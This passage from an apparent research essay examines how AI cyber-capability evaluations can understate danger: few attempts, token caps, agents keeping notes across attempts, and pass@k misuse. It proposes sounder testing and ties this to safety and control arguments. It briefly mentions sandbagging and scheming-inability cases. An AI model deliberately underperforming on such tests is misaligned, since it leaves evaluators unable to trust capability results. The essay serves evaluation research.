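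Two papers draw more heavily on safety engineering. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reworks existing sketches with methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, and includes a case study on deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates, including the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That claim covers a system that keeps a folder of notes between attempts, so tests in which every attempt starts fresh can't support it by themselves.

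### How many attempts evaluators allow

The number of attempts behind a reported success rate is often small. Wei and colleagues listed the numbers for several evaluations up to early 2025, including one on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. AISI has published its own numbers for 2026. The last column shows how high *p* could still be on a task where every attempt failed:

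| Evaluation | Attempts per task | Upper bound on *p* after only failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 3 | 63% |
| NYU CTF | 5 | 45% |
| British and American institutes, OpenAI's o1 | 10 | 26% |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 16 | 17% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 10% |
| AISI, capture-the-flag tasks, 2026 | 5 | 45% |
| AISI, simulated networks, 2026 | 10 | 26% |

As far as the published descriptions show, these are all counts of fresh attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses AISI's cyber data and describes the runs as independent.

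AISI makes few attempts but gives each one a large budget of up to 50 million tokens on the harder capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on the networks. One network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of that model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. The improvement may not be real, since two versions with the same success rate would differ by at least this much 37% of the time. Digital Watch reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI's later post reported 3 in 10, a difference of one run that could be luck.

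The results on a second network cast more doubt on inability claims. The early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A claim that the model was incapable of this attack would therefore have held for only one version. The early version's failures were also weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers.

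A general claim that the strongest models can't carry out cyberattacks is no longer plausible. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a test on real systems, done with OpenAI, in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Inability arguments may still work for weaker models, for other kinds of danger, or for particular tasks that a strong model keeps failing. The count of 140 unsolved challenges doesn't show how close Astra came to solving them.

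### Whether the tests drew out the model's full ability

A low *p* may be due to the token budget. AISI limits some of its tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect score on one of the longest tasks under that limit, but solved it on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

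McFadyen and colleagues looked for the point where more tokens stop helping. On software repairs, nearly doubling the usual budget added only 0.3 percentage points. On advanced mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even results at that budget may understate what the models can do.

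Goemans and colleagues use the term "prosaic underelicitation" for tests in which evaluators don't try hard enough to draw out an agent's abilities. They recommend using a separate set of practice tasks to improve the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little benefit. This can raise *p*, but it doesn't replace a test of failure-informed retries, because the agent can't learn about a particular target from practice tasks.

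A low success rate may also result from "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Extra attempts help little against this, because a model that holds back on one attempt may do so on all of them.

The developer also has to make clear which system it tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, tools and long-term memory. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in actual use. One reason was that a deployed model might have tools and accumulated context that the tested model lacked.

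### How many attempts users will make

*N* depends on whose success the claim is about. If 1,000 users each make ten attempts, *N* is 10,000 for the group and 10 for each user. At a *p* of 0.01%, there is a 63% chance that at least one user succeeds, although each user's own chance is only 0.1%. A developer can report the 0.1% figure accurately and still be wrong to conclude that nobody will succeed.

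A developer that offers a model only through its own service can watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts making them. *Safety Cases* would classify an argument that relies on these measures as a control argument, no longer purely an inability argument. A control argument holds that a system can't cause harm given the restrictions on it, so the developer needs evidence that the restrictions work and that nobody can steal the model and run it without them.

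If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and make as many attempts as they can afford. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap was narrower in later tests. AISI cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the most recent gains. Even so, limiting attempts with one company's model may not protect anyone for long if a freely available model can soon do the same.

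### Whether later attempts are likelier to succeed

All safety cases contain simplifications. A follow-up to the external review, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), recommends that developers search for those in their own arguments and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. Premise 4 is one such simplification, because it treats an agent that keeps notes as if it forgot everything.

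The security experiments gave mixed results. Rewritten prompts barely helped Wei and colleagues' agent, while CyberEvolver clearly beat fresh attempts, though perhaps not only because of what it learned about each target. Premise 4 therefore needs evidence about the particular model and kind of task.

#### Enough fresh attempts to cover the gains from learning

A developer might reply that it tested the agent on enough fresh attempts to reveal anything a learning agent could do in fewer. This argument can hold if learning is slow. The earlier agent, whose 1% chance of success rose by a fifth after every failure, was as likely to succeed within 20 attempts as an agent without memory would be within about 200. A test with 200 fresh attempts would probably have revealed the danger.

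The number of independent retries needed to match an agent grows quickly when that agent can save finished work. An agent that started over each time would need about 900 attempts to match what the five-stage agent achieved in 20 by keeping its progress. If an agent can't succeed without a fact that it learns only by failing, no number of independent retries is enough.

The CyberEvolver results suggest that the number can be very large. Going from 4 to 16 fresh attempts added 1.4 points, which left them 13.6 points behind CyberEvolver. If every further fourfold increase also added 1.4 points, catching up would take more than ten million attempts per target. That extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to be reliable, but it does show that a tester can't assume 30 or 100 fresh attempts are plenty. To use this reply, a developer would need to measure how many fresh attempts match a given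 number of failure-informed ones on similar tasks, and then run at least that many.

#### Memory that doesn't help

Memory often fails to help, and in some of Bai and colleagues' experiments it lowered the success rate. This makes premise 4 more plausible for an agent simply given a notes file. It is less reassuring about a determined attacker, who can try several kinds of memory, run some attempts without any, and delete notes that seem to mislead the agent. The premise has to hold for the best method the attacker is likely to find, and an average over methods doesn't show that.

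Better evidence would be a comparison in which several memory methods, including the strongest published ones, all failed to beat a memory-free control with the same model. The tasks would have to be ones the model rarely or never solves on a fresh attempt, since those are the tasks an inability claim is about. Old results may not carry over to new models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually got more out of large budgets, which suggests models are getting better at turning extra work into success.

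#### Detection after a failure

Attackers have little chance to use what they learn from a failure if it is likely to alert a defender. In the earlier example of an agent whose success rate doubled after each failure, learning raised its chance of eventual success by only about 6 percentage points when half of all failures ended the campaign, but by more than 50 points when 5% did.

This reply therefore needs a measured detection rate from tests with realistic defenders. AISI's network tests can't yet provide one, though AISI plans to add defences to them. The developer must also explain why an attacker couldn't practise on a copy of the target first. Because the reply depends on what defenders do, it supports a control argument rather than a claim that the model lacks the ability.

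#### Allowing for some learning

A developer could also weaken premise 4 instead of defending it. *Safety Cases* recommends showing a "margin of safety", meaning that the system is far from having the dangerous capability. Here, the developer might assume that later attempts are up to ten times as likely to succeed as the first. If 10,000 fresh attempts have all failed, *p* is at most 0.03%, so each later attempt would have at most a 0.3% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be at most 5.8%.

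The margin is hard to choose. The five-stage agent was about 75 times as likely to succeed on its twentieth attempt as on its first, so a factor of ten would have been much too small. The developer needs some data on how agents improve on tasks of that kind to pick a reasonable factor, so it may be simpler to test the agent with its memory.

### Why pass@k doesn't work for attempts that share notes

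The usual pass@k estimator is valid only when attempts are independent, because it treats every batch of *k* attempts as equally representative, whatever their order. A tester therefore can't rely on it when the agent keeps its notes from earlier attempts.

Suppose an agent fails six times, finds an approach that works on the seventh attempt, and uses it again on the eighth, ninth and tenth. It has succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts, and the estimator gives a pass@3 of 83% because most sets of three attempts include at least one of the last four. But the agent failed all of its first three attempts, and that is the only observation in the series of whether an agent succeeds within three attempts.

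The mistake is harder to spot when every attempt fails. Suppose a tester runs ten series of ten attempts each, with separate notes for each series, and all 100 attempts fail. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on *p* would be 3%. But only the first attempt in each series was made without notes, so the upper bound on the agent's first-attempt success rate is 26%. The upper bound on its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is also 26%, because the tester observed only ten complete series, all of which failed.

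A tester with 100 independent failures would get the same 26% bound for a further ten attempts, and could extend it to 20 attempts, where it is 45%. The test of agents with notes gives no bound beyond the tenth attempt, because every one of those agents might have succeeded on its eleventh.

The bound also holds only if the series are independent. If the agents can all write to the same package store, as OpenAI's could in July 2026, ten series may provide much less evidence than ten independent observations.

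### How to measure failure-informed retries

A sound test runs the agent with and without memory and counts results by series. Both versions should share the same first attempt on each task, as in the comparison by Bai and colleagues, so that neither starts ahead by luck. They should also have the same total budget, including the tokens the agent spends writing and reading notes.

The results should show *p*ₜ for each attempt and the number of series still unsolved at that point. A *p*₈ of zero means little if only three series reached the eighth attempt. Cumulative success remains the fairer comparison between the two versions, but *p*ₜ shows whether the agent was still improving when the test ended.

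McFadyen and colleagues ran an experiment that partly matches this design. They let models submit up to 999 answers to a task within one continuous run. In one condition models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, submissions after the first raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On software repairs the gains were 16 and 13 points. On the other three benchmarks in this comparison, feedback made no statistically significant difference.

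The models could see their earlier answers in both conditions, so the experiment measures the value of a verifier, not memory. A memory-free control would have to start each attempt without the earlier answers. The comparison excludes the cyber tasks because AISI had run them only with feedback.

#### When to stop

Attempts should continue until they stop bringing gains, which needs a definition. McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising when the budget runs out. If *y*(*B*) is the score at budget *B*, then:

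growth per tenfold increase in budget = [*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Under one proposed rule, growth in a score is weak when it is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. If a score rises from 40% to 41% over the last doubling of the budget, it is growing by about 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so the test should continue. A tester could apply the same measure to the number of attempts in a series.

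This rule doesn't work on a task the agent has never solved, because the success rate is flat at zero from the start and the rule would end the test almost immediately. The tester needs to measure partial progress instead. On The Last Ones, AISI counts completed steps, and the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32. If an agent reaches step 5 on its first attempt, step 9 on its third and step 14 on its sixth, its six failures are not evidence that it has reached its limit. An agent that stays at step 5 for 20 attempts provides much better evidence of inability, though agents sometimes make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

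### From a test result to a bounded claim

Suppose a developer wants to claim that one persistent user has less than a 10% chance of completing a particular simulated network attack within 20 attempts. The developer first runs ten fresh attempts, the usual test size, and they all fail. The upper bound on *p* is then 26%, which allows a cumulative success rate above 99% over 20 attempts. The test doesn't support the claim even if premise 4 is true.

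If the developer accepts premise 4 and keeps testing fresh attempts, it needs 569 failures in a row to bring the bound below 10%. If it tests the agent with memory instead, it needs 29 failed series of 20 attempts each, or 580 attempts in total. Testing premise 4 therefore takes only 11 more attempts than assuming it. However, the test takes longer because the attempts within a series have to run one after another, and the resulting bound doesn't extend past the twentieth attempt.

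A memory-free control would reuse the 29 first attempts and add another 551. It would show whether the agent is more dangerous without memory, which matters because a user can choose to work that way. It would also show whether learning caused any success that occurs. The developer could leave the control out if it cared only about the bound for the agent with memory.

If all 29 series with memory fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success within 20 attempts is below 10%. The developer also has to report the model version, the scaffold, the memory method, the token budget, whether anyone read the transcripts to help the agent, and whether the network had defenders. A different network or the next version of the model would need a new test.

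If one of the 29 series succeeds, the upper bound rises to 15% and the claim fails. The developer can't keep adding series until the bound drops below 10%, because the calculation assumes the number of series was fixed in advance. A tester who wants to decide when to stop as results come in needs a statistical method designed for that. AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

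The claim also covers only one user. If ten users each have the highest chance of success that the test allows, and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Stricter limits require much more testing. *Safety Cases* mentions 0.1% as a possible limit on the chance of a catastrophe, and meeting that limit for one user on this one task would take 2,995 series without a success. Even the original 580 attempts could use 58 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

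An indirect argument can take fewer resources. If the attack is impossible without a certain step, the developer can test that step alone by starting the agent just before it. An agent that can't get past the step can't complete the attack, so an upper bound on its success rate at the step is also an upper bound on its success rate at the whole attack, as long as the agent has at least as much time for the step in the test as it would in a real attack. These attempts are much shorter than attempts at the whole attack, so the developer can run many more of them.

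But the developer then has to show that there is no way around the step. Some of the clearest counterexamples in the external review were to Google DeepMind's assumption that causing severe harm would take exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth, so a model could fail every stealth test and still be able to cause harm on that scale.
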